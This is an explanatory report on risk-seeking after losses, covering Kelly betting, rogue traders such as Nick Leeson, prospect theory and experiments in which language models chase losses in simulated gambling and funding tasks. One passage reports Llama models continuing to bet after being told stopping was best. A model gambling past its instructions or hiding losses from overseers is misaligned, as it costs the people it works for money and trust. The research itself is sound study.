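The danger of doubling is also hard to see in a trader's record. A trader who went through this sequence once a day would have about a 66% chance of going 250 days without a losing day. Brown and Steenbeek, in *Doubling*, point out that a trader who doubles appears to have considerable skill until the ruinous loss. Before that happens, his employer may trust him with more money, which makes the eventual loss larger.

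### Betting for long-run growth

A gambler who wants his money to grow over many bets should stake less after losses. In *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, Kelly (1956) worked out how a gambler with useful information can make his capital grow as fast as possible. On even-money bets, the gambler should stake a fraction of his current money equal to his chance of winning minus his chance of losing.

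To see why, suppose he wins each bet with probability p, loses with probability q and always stakes a fraction f of what he has. Each win multiplies his money by 1 + f, and each loss multiplies it by 1 − f. Over many bets, his money grows at an average rate per bet of

p log(1 + f) + q log(1 − f).

This is largest when p/(1 + f) = q/(1 − f), which gives f = p − q. If he wins 60% of the time, he should stake 20% of his money. With $100, he stakes $20. If he loses, he has $80 and stakes $16, and if he loses again, he has $64 and stakes $12.80. A player who also starts with $100 but doubles her stake after each loss would lose $20, then $40, and have only $40 left for a third bet of $80.

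The formula gives a stake of zero when p and q are equal, and a Kelly bettor should also stake nothing when the game is unfavourable. He would therefore never play roulette to recover a loss. A loss cannot put him behind schedule, because he has no target to reach by a certain time.

A bettor with a 60% chance of winning each bet maximises his average wealth by staking everything every time. After ten bets, his $100 becomes $619 on average, but he has a 99.4% chance of losing everything. The average comes entirely from the rare case where he wins all ten bets and has $102,400. Under Kelly's rule, the average is only $148, but the median is about $122 and he never loses everything.

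### Reaching a goal by a deadline

A deadline can justify a stake that would otherwise be reckless, even when the odds are favourable. Suppose a bettor has $50, needs $100, and has a 60% chance of winning each even-money bet. With unlimited time, he could make very small bets and be almost certain to succeed. With three bets left, his best first stake is $25, which gives him a 65% chance overall. With one bet left, he must stake all $50, for a 60% chance. If he followed Kelly's rule over the last three bets, staking 20% of his money each time, even three wins would leave him with only $86.40.

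Browne (1999), in *Reaching goals by a deadline*, studied the same problem for an investor who can trade continuously and wants the best chance of reaching a goal in time. Suppose he can hold cash or a single risky asset, cash earns no interest and he can borrow freely. If his wealth is W and his goal is G, the amount he should hold in the risky asset is

G × φ(d) / (σ√T).

T is the time left in years, and σ measures how much the asset's price varies over a year. A proportion W/G of the area under the standard normal curve lies to the left of d, and φ(d) is the height of the curve at d.

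Suppose an investor has $90, needs $100 and can buy an asset with an annual volatility of 20%. With a year left, he should hold $88 of it, almost all his money. If he still has $90 with a month left, he should borrow to hold $304, and with a week left, $633, about seven times his wealth. If he had $99 with a month left, he would need to hold only $46. So an investor who is still well short of the goal must increase his exposure sharply as time runs out, while one who has almost reached it needs much less.

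The formula does not depend on the asset's average return, as long as that return is above zero. Under Kelly's rule, a bettor with half the edge would stake half as much, but this investor would take the same position in a barely profitable investment as in a very good one. He ends up with either the full $100 or nothing, because money that falls short of the goal has no value to him. *Hedging goals* (Krabichler and Wunsch, 2023) extends Browne's approach to investors who also care how far short they fall, which gives them a reason not to risk everything.

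### Animals that need to survive the night

Biologists have applied similar reasoning to animals looking for food. Suppose a small bird needs 100 units of energy to live until morning and has time to visit one more feeding place. One place always provides 30 units. The other provides 50 units half the time and nothing otherwise, for an average of 25. A bird that already has 80 units should choose the first place, because it will certainly survive. A bird with 60 units would die if it chose the first place, but has a 50% chance of surviving at the second.

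Under the more general energy-budget rule, an animal should avoid risk when the safe food source would provide enough energy and seek risk when it would not. The bird alone bears any loss from its gamble, so there is no conflict with a principal.

*Triumphs and trials of the risk paradigm* (Kacelnik and El Mouden, 2013) credits a 1980 paper by Caraco, Martindale and Whittam with transforming research on foraging. In the 1980 experiments, yellow-eyed juncos, small North American birds, chose between a fixed number of seeds and a varying number with the same average. The birds tended to prefer the fixed number when it would meet their energy needs and the varying number when the fixed number would not. Caraco and other colleagues later found a similar change when they cooled the birds' surroundings from 19°C to 1°C, which made the birds use more energy. This is a good test because the researchers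 themselves put the birds in the worse position.

The rule shows when a gamble would help an animal survive, but it has not reliably predicted what animals choose. Many later experiments did not find the predicted switch. Whether or not they have enough energy, animals often avoid variation in the amount of food but prefer variation in the wait for it, and the rule does not explain this difference. Laboratory animals may also never come close enough to starvation for the rule to matter. *On the origin of risk sensitivity* reviews empirical and theoretical challenges to the rule and proposes a version in which preferences change gradually instead of switching at a threshold.

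### Nick Leeson at Barings

A rogue trader makes large bets with his employer's money without permission. Nick Leeson did this at Barings, a London merchant bank more than 230 years old, and caused its collapse in February 1995.

Leeson ran Barings' futures business in Singapore from July 1992. He was supposed to profit from small differences between the Singapore and Osaka prices of futures on the Nikkei 225, an index of Japanese share prices. This carries little risk because a trader who buys futures on one exchange sells the same amount on the other. But within days of starting, Leeson opened account 88888, supposedly for correcting small errors, and used it for one-sided bets. He had the account removed from the reports on the office's market activity. According to Brown and Steenbeek, he also adjusted prices so that the official accounts gained money at the hidden account's expense,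 which made him look like a star trader.

The Chancellor of the Exchequer told Parliament that the hidden losses had passed £20 million by the end of 1993 and £200 million by the end of 1994 (Hansard, 1995). Barings had about £350 million of capital at that point, according to the Reserve Bank of Australia's *Implications of the Barings Collapse for Bank Supervisors* (1995), so it might have survived if it had discovered the losses then. Its draft accounts for 1994 instead showed a profit of £102 million.

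By early 1995, Leeson was betting that Japanese shares would rise and Japanese government bonds would fall. He had also sold options on the Nikkei, which brought in money immediately but would leave him owing a great deal if the index moved sharply. On January 17 an earthquake struck Kobe, and share prices fell. Leeson bought more Nikkei futures, until he held 49% of all outstanding March contracts. In early February he briefly recovered his losses since the start of the year. Then all his markets moved against him, and the total loss reached £827 million by February 27. Closing his remaining positions raised it to £927 million, and about a quarter of the gross losses came on a single day.

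Brown and Steenbeek tested whether Leeson was doubling, first by looking at trading volume on the whole Singapore exchange, where his trades were large enough to affect the totals. If he was doubling, volume should have risen after days when prices moved against him, but not after days when they moved in his favour. They found this pattern in Nikkei futures between November 1994 and the collapse. After a day when prices moved 1% against his combined bets on shares and bonds, the exchange traded about 4,400 more Nikkei contracts, compared with a normal level of about 26,000. The pattern was absent from July to October 1994 and much weaker after Leeson left. They found no sign of it in bond futures.

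They also compared Leeson's own positions with his running losses over his last month. His positions grew as his losses mounted, and the relationship was significant at the 1% level. He sold only modest amounts, and only when he was ahead of where he had been on January 26.

These tests support the view that Leeson raised his stakes as he lost, although he did not double them exactly. A larger position in a falling market also produces larger losses, so the second test would show a link even if he had increased his position for some other reason. The volume test mostly avoids this problem by using the previous day's prices, but it covers everyone trading in the unsettled weeks around the earthquake.

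Leeson opened the hidden account before he had any large loss to recover, so falling behind does not explain why he started. In his memoir, quoted by Brown and Steenbeek, he describes turning a £6 million loss back into a profit in July 1993 and using the account again the following Monday. A trader who only wanted to recover his losses would have stopped once he had done so. Leeson also writes that he was "increasingly sure" that doubling would pay off, so he may have thought his bets were good ones. The official inquiry could not determine his motives, partly because he refused to cooperate. His described determination to win back losses fits a psychological explanation as well as a financial one.

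### How hiding losses keeps the betting going

A player who doubles her bets at a casino has to stop when she runs out of money or reaches the table's limit. A bank trader should have to stop much sooner, because his managers will see the loss and close his positions. Leeson could continue because he also ran the back office, which recorded and settled his trades.

One of Leeson's methods was to enter a false trade at the end of the day and reverse it the next morning. Brown and Steenbeek give an example in which a client has sold 30,000 contracts and Leeson's hidden account, 88888, has bought 27,000. The exchange would demand a cash deposit, called margin, on all 57,000. A false sale of 26,000 contracts from the hidden account would reduce the number requiring margin to 5,000. Leeson could then hold a much larger position with the same amount of cash.

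Even so, he needed more and more money from London. He told his managers that the supposedly safe trading required large deposits, and they sent the money without checking it against his positions. According to Hansard, managers generally believed they were lending to clients, but did not ask why they had lent over £300 million against only about £31 million of collateral. The Reserve Bank of Australia notes that by the end, Barings had sent Singapore twice the group's capital. Barings' internal auditors had recommended in 1994 that Leeson give up control of the back office, but the bank did not make the change. The Independent reported that inspectors in Singapore concluded managers could have stayed ignorant only if they had "persistently shut themselves from the truth".

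Hiding losses also changes what the trader has to lose. If he reports a small loss immediately, he may get only a reprimand. Once he has falsified records to hide £20 million, admitting it would probably cost him his career and could send him to prison. A larger loss would add little to that punishment, so hiding the first one limits how much more he personally can lose by continuing to bet. He also has to stay in the job and keep deceiving people, since a replacement could discover the fraud.

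Brown and Steenbeek report that if Barings had stopped Leeson a few weeks earlier, at the end of January 1995, the loss would have been about a quarter of its final size, and the bank could probably have absorbed it.

### Kweku Adoboli and Jérôme Kerviel

Kweku Adoboli lost $2.3 billion at the London office of the Swiss bank UBS in 2011. The UK's financial regulator found that he had disguised his positions by recording real trades late and inventing others that seemed to cancel out his risks. It fined UBS £29.7 million for weak controls, and a London court sentenced Adoboli to seven years in prison for fraud.

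Jérôme Kerviel cost the French bank Société Générale €4.9 billion in January 2008. He too had invented trades that appeared to offset his bets. The bank's own investigation found that he had been down by more than €2 billion in mid-2007, but had recovered and was hiding a profit of about €1.4 billion by the end of the year, because reporting it would have exposed the bets that produced it. In January he built up a position of about €50 billion, betting that European shares would rise, and the bank lost heavily when it discovered the position and sold it in a falling market. Because he started the year far ahead, his final bets do not fit gambling for resurrection, although those he made while he was losing in 2007 might.

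## Risk-seeking after losses in people and language models

Nick Leeson's determination to win back his losses may have had little to do with his contract. If training on human text has given language models the same habit of chasing losses, they might gamble even when their rewards give them no reason to.

### Prospect theory

Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed the best-known account of risk-seeking when people face losses in *Prospect Theory* (1979). They asked 95 people to choose between imaginary sums in Israeli pounds, when a typical family earned about 3,000 a month. 80% of them chose a certain gain of 3,000 over an 80% chance of gaining 4,000. When the amounts were losses, 92% chose an 80% chance of losing 4,000 over a certain loss of 3,000. The gamble loses 3,200 on average, so most people accepted a larger average loss for a chance of losing nothing. Kahneman and Tversky called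 this reversal the reflection effect.

Another pair of questions shows that the starting point affects whether people gamble. One group imagined receiving 1,000 pounds and then chose between another 500 for certain and an even chance of another 1,000. In this group, 16% gambled. A second group imagined receiving 2,000 and then chose between losing 500 for certain and an even chance of losing 1,000. In that group, 69% gambled. Both groups were choosing between ending with 1,500 for certain and an even chance of ending with 1,000 or 2,000.

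Prospect theory explains this by assuming that people value changes from a reference point rather than their total wealth. In Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 version, a gain of x has a value of x^0.88 and a loss of x has a value of −2.25 × x^0.88. Because the exponent is below 1, each further pound lost matters a little less than the one before. A certain loss of 500 has a value of about −534 and an even chance of losing 1,000 has a value of about −491, so the gamble is more attractive. To explain the choices between 3,000 and 4,000, the theory must also assume that people give probabilities weights that differ from their true size.

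The number 2.25 measures loss aversion, the extra weight that people give to losses, which makes them more cautious about a bet that could either win or lose. Their willingness to gamble when they are already losing comes instead from the exponent, which makes the value curve convex below the reference point. A person could therefore chase losses with or without loss aversion.

The original choices have replicated well. Ruggeri and colleagues (2020) put the 1979 questions to 4,098 people in 19 countries, and 94% of the items gave the same result, though some effects were weaker. The size of loss aversion is more disputed. Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, cite three analyses of earlier experiments. One covered 150 studies and found that losses weighed 1.96 times as much as gains on average, and another covered 17 studies and found an average of 1.31. The third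 reanalysed the data from the 150 studies and found a ratio of only 1.07 for bets with equal gains and losses that the experimenters had not arranged in order.

### Trying to break even

In *Gambling with the House Money and Trying to Break Even* (1990), Richard Thaler and Eric Johnson studied how an earlier result affects the next bet. Thaler later summarised some of the results, which came from business students who played for real money.

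| What had just happened | Safe option | Gamble | Share who gambled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Won $30 | No change | Even chance of winning or losing $9 | 70% |
| Lost $30 | No change | Even chance of winning or losing $9 | 40% |
| Lost $30 | $10 for certain | One-in-three chance of winning $30 | 60% |

After a loss, most students accepted a bet that could win back what they had lost, but most refused one that could not, a pattern known as the break-even effect.

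The value function shows how it could arise. Suppose a student who has lost $30 still compares everything with the money she started with. If she takes the certain $10, she is down $20, which has a value of about −31. If she gambles, she has a two-in-three chance of staying down $30 and otherwise breaks even, which is worth about −30. She therefore gambles. But if she has accepted the loss and measures from her new position, the certain $10 is worth 7.6 and the gamble only 6.7, so she takes the money. (These figures use the true probabilities.)

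Some evidence from outside the laboratory suggests that people take more risk after losses. Coval and Shumway (2005) found that professional traders at the Chicago Board of Trade tended to take more risk in the afternoon after losing money in the morning. Post and colleagues (2008) found that contestants on the television show *Deal or No Deal* took more risk after bad luck, but also after good luck. Other studies have found that people become more careful after a loss.

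*The Realization Effect* (Alex Imas, 2016) offers an explanation for the conflict. Participants could bet up to $2 in each of four rounds on a lottery with a one-in-six chance of paying seven times the stake. Some of those who had lost in the first three rounds had to hand over the money before the last round, while others did not settle until the end. Participants whose losses were still unsettled, called paper losses, raised their bets, while those who had already paid, and so had realised losses, cut them. Imas proposed that settling a loss moves the reference point, so the person no longer sees the next bet as a chance to undo it.

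Later work has mostly supported the finding but narrowed its scope. *Representation Without Control* (Walsh and Barkett, 2026) reports that Flepp and colleagues found a similar pattern in casino records. Merkle and colleagues found it for gains too, but only when the lottery offered a small chance of a large win. An employer who makes a trader close a losing position may therefore reduce his willingness to bet again, as well as his opportunity to do so.

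### Paying more for a failing project

Barry Staw described a related habit, which he called escalation of commitment, in *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976). He asked 240 business students to play a manager who splits research money between two divisions of a company. Some students first chose which division should receive $10 million, while others learned that a predecessor had made the choice. They then read how the division had done and split another $20 million. Students who had personally chosen a division that then did badly gave it about $13 million on average, while the averages in the other groups were between about $8 million and $9.5 million.

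The sunk-cost effect is a simpler version, in which people continue a project because they have already spent money on it. Arkes and Blumer (1985) asked people whether an airline should spend its last $1 million of research money on developing a plane when a competitor already had a better one. If the company had already spent $9 million on the project, 85% said yes, compared with 17% if it had spent nothing.

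The evidence for these findings is more mixed than the evidence for the reflection effect. Armstrong, Coviello and Safranek (1993) found little sign of escalation among 365 people in seven comparisons, although much other research supports it. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026) uses a difference of about 35 percentage points as the human benchmark for the sunk-cost effect, about half of what Arkes and Blumer found. Escalation can also be mere persistence, as when a manager keeps paying for a hopeless project to avoid admitting a mistake.

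### Language models and one-off gambles

Researchers have tested language models with one-off choices between gambles, with sequences of bets, and with decisions about funding failing projects. The model itself incurs losses only in the sequences of bets.

Early models often gave human-like answers to one-off questions. Binz and Schulz found that GPT-3, released in 2020, reproduced several effects from prospect theory, including choosing differently when the same outcomes were reworded. Much of this pattern had disappeared by the release of GPT-4o in 2024. *How Personality Traits Shape LLM Risk-Taking Behaviour* (2025) found that GPT-4o valued gambles close to their average payoffs unless the prompt gave it a different personality.

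A more recent comparison suggests that a model's training matters more than its age. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, offered the same pairs of gambles to 20 models and 360 people. Models trained to reason, such as GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose much like an agent that always takes the gamble with the higher average payoff. Their choices had correlations of between 0.86 and 1 with that agent's, and were nearly the same whether the gambles were described as gains or losses. For conversational models such as GPT-4.1, the correlations were below 0.5, and rewording gains as losses changed their choices more than it changed people's.

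Neither kind of model closely resembled the human group. The highest correlation between a leading model and the people was 0.42. Ge and colleagues chose gambles on which people are known to depart from the average, so the gap may be smaller on ordinary choices. They also compared open models from the same family with different training. Training in mathematical reasoning seemed to explain most of the difference between the two kinds.

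The models in that study behaved more like people when they saw a list of past results instead of stated odds. The change was usually moderate for reasoning models and large for conversational ones. Agents seldom know the exact odds of their actions in real use, so tests with stated probabilities may make models look more consistent than they would be there.

Several researchers have also fitted the prospect theory formula to models' choices. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, Marks and Vollberg (2026) had nine models choose between a sure amount and a 50/50 gamble, with stakes from 20 pence to £12. Their estimates of loss aversion ranged from 0.88 to 1.59, compared with the usual human estimates of about 2. Five of the models, including GPT-5.2, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3 Flash, took the gamble at least 94% of the time when its average payoff was higher than the sure amount,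 and at most 10% of the time when it was lower. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) also found values near 1 for reasoning versions of Qwen3, a family of open models. If the lowest estimate for people is right, though, models and people barely differ in loss aversion.

A value near 1 means that a model gives losses and gains about equal weight, but it does not measure how the model bets once it is losing. *Developmental trajectories of decision making and affective dynamics in large language models* (2026) comes closer, because some of its questions offered only a choice between a certain loss and an even chance of either a larger loss or none. On these questions, GPT-4.1 gambled more often than GPT-4o, which gambled more often than GPT-4. An agent that maximised its average result would have gambled on a quarter of them. The ranking alone does not show whether the newer models had become more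 human-like or better at spotting the questions where gambling gave the better average result.

### When the story says the model is behind

The largest shift toward risk appeared in a sports scenario. In *An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk*, Payne (2025) asked five models (GPT-4o, o3, Gemini 1.5 Pro, and Claude Sonnet 4 with and without extended reasoning) to coach a team with two minutes left in a championship game. The models chose the riskiest play 0.8% of the time when the score was tied and 85.6% of the time when the team trailed by 15 points.

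The models had no reason to switch based on the stated numbers. In both versions, the safe play earned half a point for certain and the riskiest play had a 25% chance of earning two points. Neither could make up a deficit of 15. But a real team that far behind has little to lose by attacking, and the models may have responded more to the familiar situation than to the numbers. The wording of the options also changed, with the losing version presenting the riskiest play as a way to stop the game from becoming "unwinnable".

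Other stories with the same numbers gave different results. In a business merger, the wording made almost no difference. In a story about changing careers, the models took less risk when they faced a loss, choosing the safe option 87.2% of the time, compared with 41.6% when they stood to gain. Payne also gave GPT-4o and o3 the choices in purely mathematical form, and the effect disappeared. These results are evidence against a general preference for risk after losses, because such a preference would not reverse between stories or require a story at all.

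A model can also move closer to gambling while still choosing the safe option. In *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026) tested Jev, a model that returns a choice and a probability for each option. They used a well-known problem in which the share of people choosing the certain option falls from 72% to 22% when the outcomes are worded as losses. Jev still chose the certain option 97% of the time, down from 100%, but the probability it gave to the risky option rose by an average of 34 percentage points. In a new version of the problem, the loss wording lowered that probability by 11 points. Jev may have learned the human pattern from discussions of the original problem without applying it more widely.

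### Bets after losses in the same session

*Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* is the main study of repeated bets. Six models each started with $100 and played a simulated slot machine. Each bet had a 30% chance of paying three times the stake, so the model lost an average of 10 cents per dollar bet. It could stop at any time, and stopping gave the best expected result. In some games every bet was $10, and in others the model could choose a bet from $5 to $100. Each model played 1,600 games under each betting rule.

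| Model | Year of release | Bankrupt with $10 bets | Bankrupt with free choice of bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2024 | 0.4% | 72.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2025 | 3.1% | 48.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2024 | 0% | 21.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 2024 | 0% | 20.5% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 2025 | 0% | 6.3% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 2024 | 0% | 5.4% |

Four of these models date from 2024, and all six are small or low-cost, so the rates are weak evidence about the strongest models now in use. The comparison is also uneven, because a model that bets $10 at a time cannot lose $100 in fewer than ten rounds. In 320 of Gemini's 769 bankrupt games, the model lost everything on its first bet, so those bankruptcies did not come from chasing losses.

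The researchers therefore ran a fairer comparison with three of the models. They fixed the stake in some games and let the model bet any amount up to that stake in others. Letting the model choose still raised the bankruptcy rate by an average of 7 to 45 percentage points, depending on the limit. At a limit of $70, GPT-4o-mini went bankrupt in 40% of games when it could choose its bets and in none when every bet was fixed at $70, even though the bets it chose averaged about $21.

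An experiment with Llama 3.1 8B helps to explain why smaller bets did more damage.

| Betting rule | Bankrupt | Average rounds played | Average bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| $70 every round | 2% | 1.0 | $68 |
| Model picks one stake up to $70 and keeps it | 5% | 1.9 | $37 |
| Model picks a new stake each round, up to $70 | 85% | 15.9 | $31 |
| Model picks a new stake each round, up to $100 | 80% | 15.1 | $31 |

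The researchers attribute the danger to being able to choose again after a loss, but the betting rules also gave the model different options after losing. With a fixed stake of $70, a model that lost its first bet had $30 left and could continue only by staking all of it. If it could choose its stake, it could continue by betting $5. As in roulette, many small bets in a losing game are more likely to end in ruin than one large bet. Much of the difference in bankruptcy therefore comes from playing for longer, which is harmful but is not the same as taking a larger gamble because of a loss.

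Bet sizes give more direct evidence. When the models could choose, their bet as a share of their balance rose by 58% on average after a single loss and by 28% after a single win. With fixed $10 bets, it rose by 10% after a loss, only because the balance had shrunk. The measure counts every fall as zero, which inflates the average. A model that switched at random between $10 and $20 would score 25% even if its balance never changed. Losses also shrink the balance and wins increase it, so some difference between the two would appear even if the model ignored the result. Still, 58% is well above the 10% seen with fixed bets, so some of the models probably raised their bets in response to losses.

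### What a stated goal does

The same researchers used a second game to distinguish risk-seeking from a failure to calculate. Each round, a model could leave with its money or pick one of three investments. In the version for open models, all three lost 10% on average but differed in variance. The safest had a 50% chance of paying 1.8 times the stake, and the riskiest had a 10% chance of paying nine times.

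Prompts that told the model to set its own target almost doubled the bankruptcy rate, from about 19% to 36%, and led models to choose the riskiest investment more often. The increase in bankruptcies came mainly from the four commercial models, whose rate rose by about 25 percentage points. The rate for the two open models rose by only 2 points, which could be chance. Telling the model to maximise its reward had no clear effect in this game.

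A model that was actually pursuing its target could sensibly choose more variance, like the roulette player who needed $100. One reply from Claude 3.5 Haiku resembles the break-even effect. It had started with $100 and had $66 left when it wrote, "I want to reach at least $100 by the end of the game".

In games with the target prompt, the models raised a stated target during play about 25–37% of the time, whereas a careful gambler would stop on reaching the sum she needed. Nobody required the models to reach any particular sum, and they could have set a target of $100 and left at once.

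Models still went bankrupt often when the prompt gave both the odds and the payout, though their bankruptcy rates were about 5 to 8 percentage points lower than with other prompts that had the same number of added instructions. In a separate test with a $70 limit, the researchers told the models that the game lost money on average and that stopping immediately was best. The bankruptcy rate fell from 32% to 2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 82% to 47% for Llama. Gemini may have failed to work out or apply the average on its own, while Llama often kept playing even after being told that stopping was best.

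### Language models with failing projects

Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025), in *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, repeated Staw's experiment with o4-mini, a reasoning model from OpenAI. Staw's students had given more money to a failing division if they had chosen it themselves, but the model gave slightly less. It gave an average of $4.65 million out of $20 million to a failing division it had chosen, and $5.18 million to one a predecessor had chosen. Successful divisions received about $14 million whoever had chosen them. In 500 cases where the model acted as an adviser, it never endorsed another executive's plan to put more money into a failing division.

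The study also contains two results that seem to show strong escalation, but neither is convincing. When two copies of the model decided together as equals, the reported escalation rate was 99.2%, compared with 46.2% when one was in charge. The published figures are inconsistent. The study gives the average share of money going to one of the divisions as 0.992 for equals and 0.462 for the other pairs. The two groups were nearly the same size, so the overall average should be about 0.73, but the study reports 0.487.

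In the other case, the model played a finance executive who had championed a division for over twenty years. His stock options depended on the division, his job was at risk, and he was going through a divorce and paying for a child's college education. The model gave the failing division 69% of a $50 million budget. Barkett and colleagues did not run a version without these pressures, so this figure has no baseline. The options also gave the character a financial reason to support the division, regardless of what he had already spent on it.

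Simpler sunk-cost tests have mostly found little or no effect in newer models. Bose tested gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, on textbook stories and newly invented ones. Some prompts named the experiment and some added a personality, but earlier spending did not make the model more likely to continue in any version. Imperatrice and colleagues collected 2,000 responses from Jev, all of them refusals to invest, but mentioning earlier spending raised the probability Jev gave to investing from 1% or less to between 6% and 9%.

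Older results were less consistent. *CogBias* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Malberg and colleagues in which language models recommended continuing failing projects once the prompt mentioned sunk costs. Imperatrice and colleagues cite work from 2026 in which the size and direction of sunk-cost effects varied between models. Not finding the effect in three or four models does not rule it out in others.

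### Why models sometimes look human

Imitation of human text is an obvious explanation, and it has some direct support. Yechiam and Tarabeih gave two 2024 models, GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5, reports about how people bet. When a report described people as loss-averse, the models became loss-averse too, even if the report called this a bias. The models also showed more loss aversion when a scientific paper reported more of it. Because the reports were in the prompt, this does not prove that models pick up biases the same way in training, but it makes that more plausible.

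Bose's results also point to imitation. In gpt-oss-120B, rewording gains as losses had an effect only when the prompt named the experiment. The model may have given the answer it associated with the experiment, or treated the name as an instruction. But imitation does not explain everything. Human writing contains many examples of people putting more money into failing ventures, yet o4-mini and gpt-oss-120B did not copy them. In the slot-machine study, the researchers gave models a prompt containing a sample game in which the player kept raising the stakes. Compared with a cautious sample game, this clearly increased bankruptcies in only one of six tests with commercial models. An arithmetic error in the samples may have contributed to that increase by making the escalating player look more successful.

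Whether a model falls back on such patterns may depend on how well it can calculate. This would explain why reasoning models stay close to the average and why Payne's effect vanished when the problem was purely mathematical. Training in mathematics may therefore remove the psychological reason to gamble, but a model with no break-even effect could still have an incentive to gamble if its losses were capped, like those of the AI assistant described by Jarne Ornia and colleagues.

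The role a prompt assigns can affect a model's risk-taking more than its losses do. In *Persona-Conditioned Risk Behavior in Large Language Models*, Dubedy (2026) had GPT-4.1 play slot machines as a rich, middle-income or poor person. The poor character played for an average of 37.4 rounds, compared with 1.1 for the rich one. Dubedy explains this with prospect theory, arguing that the poor character acted as if it were facing losses. But the rich character started with $10,000 and an instruction to avoid unnecessary risk, while the poor one started with $50 and an instruction to take "calculated risks", so the model may just have followed its instructions. Its estimate of the risk also hardly changed over the rounds, which suggests that the role mattered more than the results.

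### Keeping the options the same

None of these studies holds the options fixed and varies only how far behind the model is. In the slot-machine games, losing leaves a model with less money, which changes the bets it can make. Payne rewrote the options along with the score. Dubedy changed the character, the balance and the goal together. In the replication of Staw's experiment, a division that had done badly was also a worse investment. Only the comparison between a model's own choice and a predecessor's avoids this problem, but it varies who made the earlier choice, not the size of the loss.

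Walsh and Barkett told a range of language models about an earlier gain or loss of varying size, then asked each time how much the model would bet in the next session, from 1 to 1,000 Swiss francs. They also specified whether the gain or loss was still on paper or had been settled. They collected more than 53,000 usable bets.

The answers did not match the human pattern. The models bet more after large paper losses, as people do, but less after small ones. They also bet more after large realised losses than after small ones, whereas people in the earlier studies became more careful after settling a loss. The size of the loss therefore affected the models' bets, but not in a way that the break-even effect or the realisation effect explains. One small model, Gemma 3 4B, had a detectable internal signal of whether a loss was on paper or settled, but strengthening or reversing that signal did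 not reliably change its bets. The prompts only described these losses, and the models had not placed the earlier bets themselves.

A cleaner experiment would let chance decide whether a model gains or loses points in the opening rounds, then offer every model the same final bet, small enough that even those that lost points could place it. If the points counted toward nothing, any extra gambling by the models that lost would be a response to the loss itself. Repeating the experiment with a required score would show how much more a model gambles when it can reach that score only by winning the bet.

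## Tournaments and risk-taking by those who trail

When agents compete, the score each one needs depends on how well the others do, so an agent can do well and still be behind. Economists use the word "tournament" for any contest that rewards people for their rank, such as a sporting event or a competition for promotion.

### A prize for coming first

Suppose two contestants reach the last round of a quiz in which only the winner gets a prize. The leader has 50 points and the other has 40. Each can choose easy questions, which give 20 points for certain, or hard questions, which give 40 points a quarter of the time, 15 points half the time and nothing otherwise. The hard questions give 17.5 points on average, so a contestant who only wanted a high score would choose the easy ones.

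| Leader chooses | Trailer chooses | Trailer's chance of winning if their luck is separate | Trailer's chance if hard questions give both the same score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Easy | 0% | 0% |
| Easy | Hard | 25% | 25% |
| Hard | Easy | 25% | 25% |
| Hard | Hard | 31% | 0% |

When the two players' luck is independent, the hard questions are better for the trailer whatever the leader does, even though they lower his average score. The easy questions are always better for the leader, because she could lose her lead on the hard ones. Chen, Hughson and Stoughton (2024) prove a general version of this result in *Strategic Mutual Fund Tournaments*, for two players who can add risk without changing their average. If good and bad luck are equally likely and large surprises are rarer than small ones, the leader should take no risk and the trailer should take as much as he can.

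Like the trader who was down $30 million, the trailing player would have no reason to gamble if the leader were 25 points ahead and chose the easy questions, because even 40 points would not be enough to catch up.

Punishing last place can also make a trailing contestant careful. Suppose a third contestant has already finished with 50 points. The trailing contestant is sure to come second if he chooses the easy questions, while the hard ones give him a 25% chance of winning and a 25% chance of coming last. If coming last would cost him his job, he may prefer to stay second. But the same punishment gives someone who is already last another reason to gamble.

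The leader can also protect herself by copying the trailer's gamble. If both contestants would get the same score from the hard questions, she keeps her lead by making the same choice as he does, and he can win only by choosing differently. When neither can see the other's choice, the best strategy for both is to choose at random. The leader then gambles as often as the trailer, who wins only 12.5% of the time. Two fund managers who can buy the same shares are in a similar position.

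Having more rivals gives the leader a reason to gamble too. Suppose she faces five contestants with 40 points each, all of whom choose the hard questions. If she plays safe, she wins only when none of them gets the top score, which happens 24% of the time. If she also chooses the hard questions, her chance of winning rises to 37%. Chen and colleagues find that with more than two players, the leader should play safe only if her lead is large enough.

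### The dispute over fund managers

A mutual fund invests money for many savers, and its manager usually earns a percentage of the fund's assets. Savers tend to move money into funds that did well in the previous calendar year. In Chen and colleagues' data, new money increased the size of the top 5% of funds by nearly 12% over the following year, and inflows rose most steeply with performance among the top fifth. A manager's payoff is therefore convex, which gives her a reason to seek risk that she would not have if her pay rose evenly with returns.

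Brown, Harlow and Starks (1996), in *Of Tournaments and Temptations*, tested whether managers respond to this incentive. They studied 334 growth-oriented funds from 1976 to 1991 and compared the volatility of their returns before and after mid-year. Funds that were behind at mid-year increased their volatility more than funds that were ahead. The effect became stronger over time, as the industry grew and investors paid more attention to performance.

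Busse (2001), in *Another Look at Mutual Fund Tournaments*, found that the tournament effect disappeared when he used daily returns. Daily data give a more precise estimate of volatility, because half a year contains more than a hundred daily returns but only six monthly ones. Busse attributed the monthly result to autocorrelation, a relationship between one day's return and the next. If gains tend to follow gains and losses to follow losses, monthly returns vary more, even if the manager has not changed the fund's risk. Goriaev and colleagues replied that monthly tests are less vulnerable to autocorrelation than daily ones, according to *Tournaments in the UK Mutual Fund Industry*, which studied 422 British funds from 1989 to 2003 and found no consistent tournament behaviour over the whole period.

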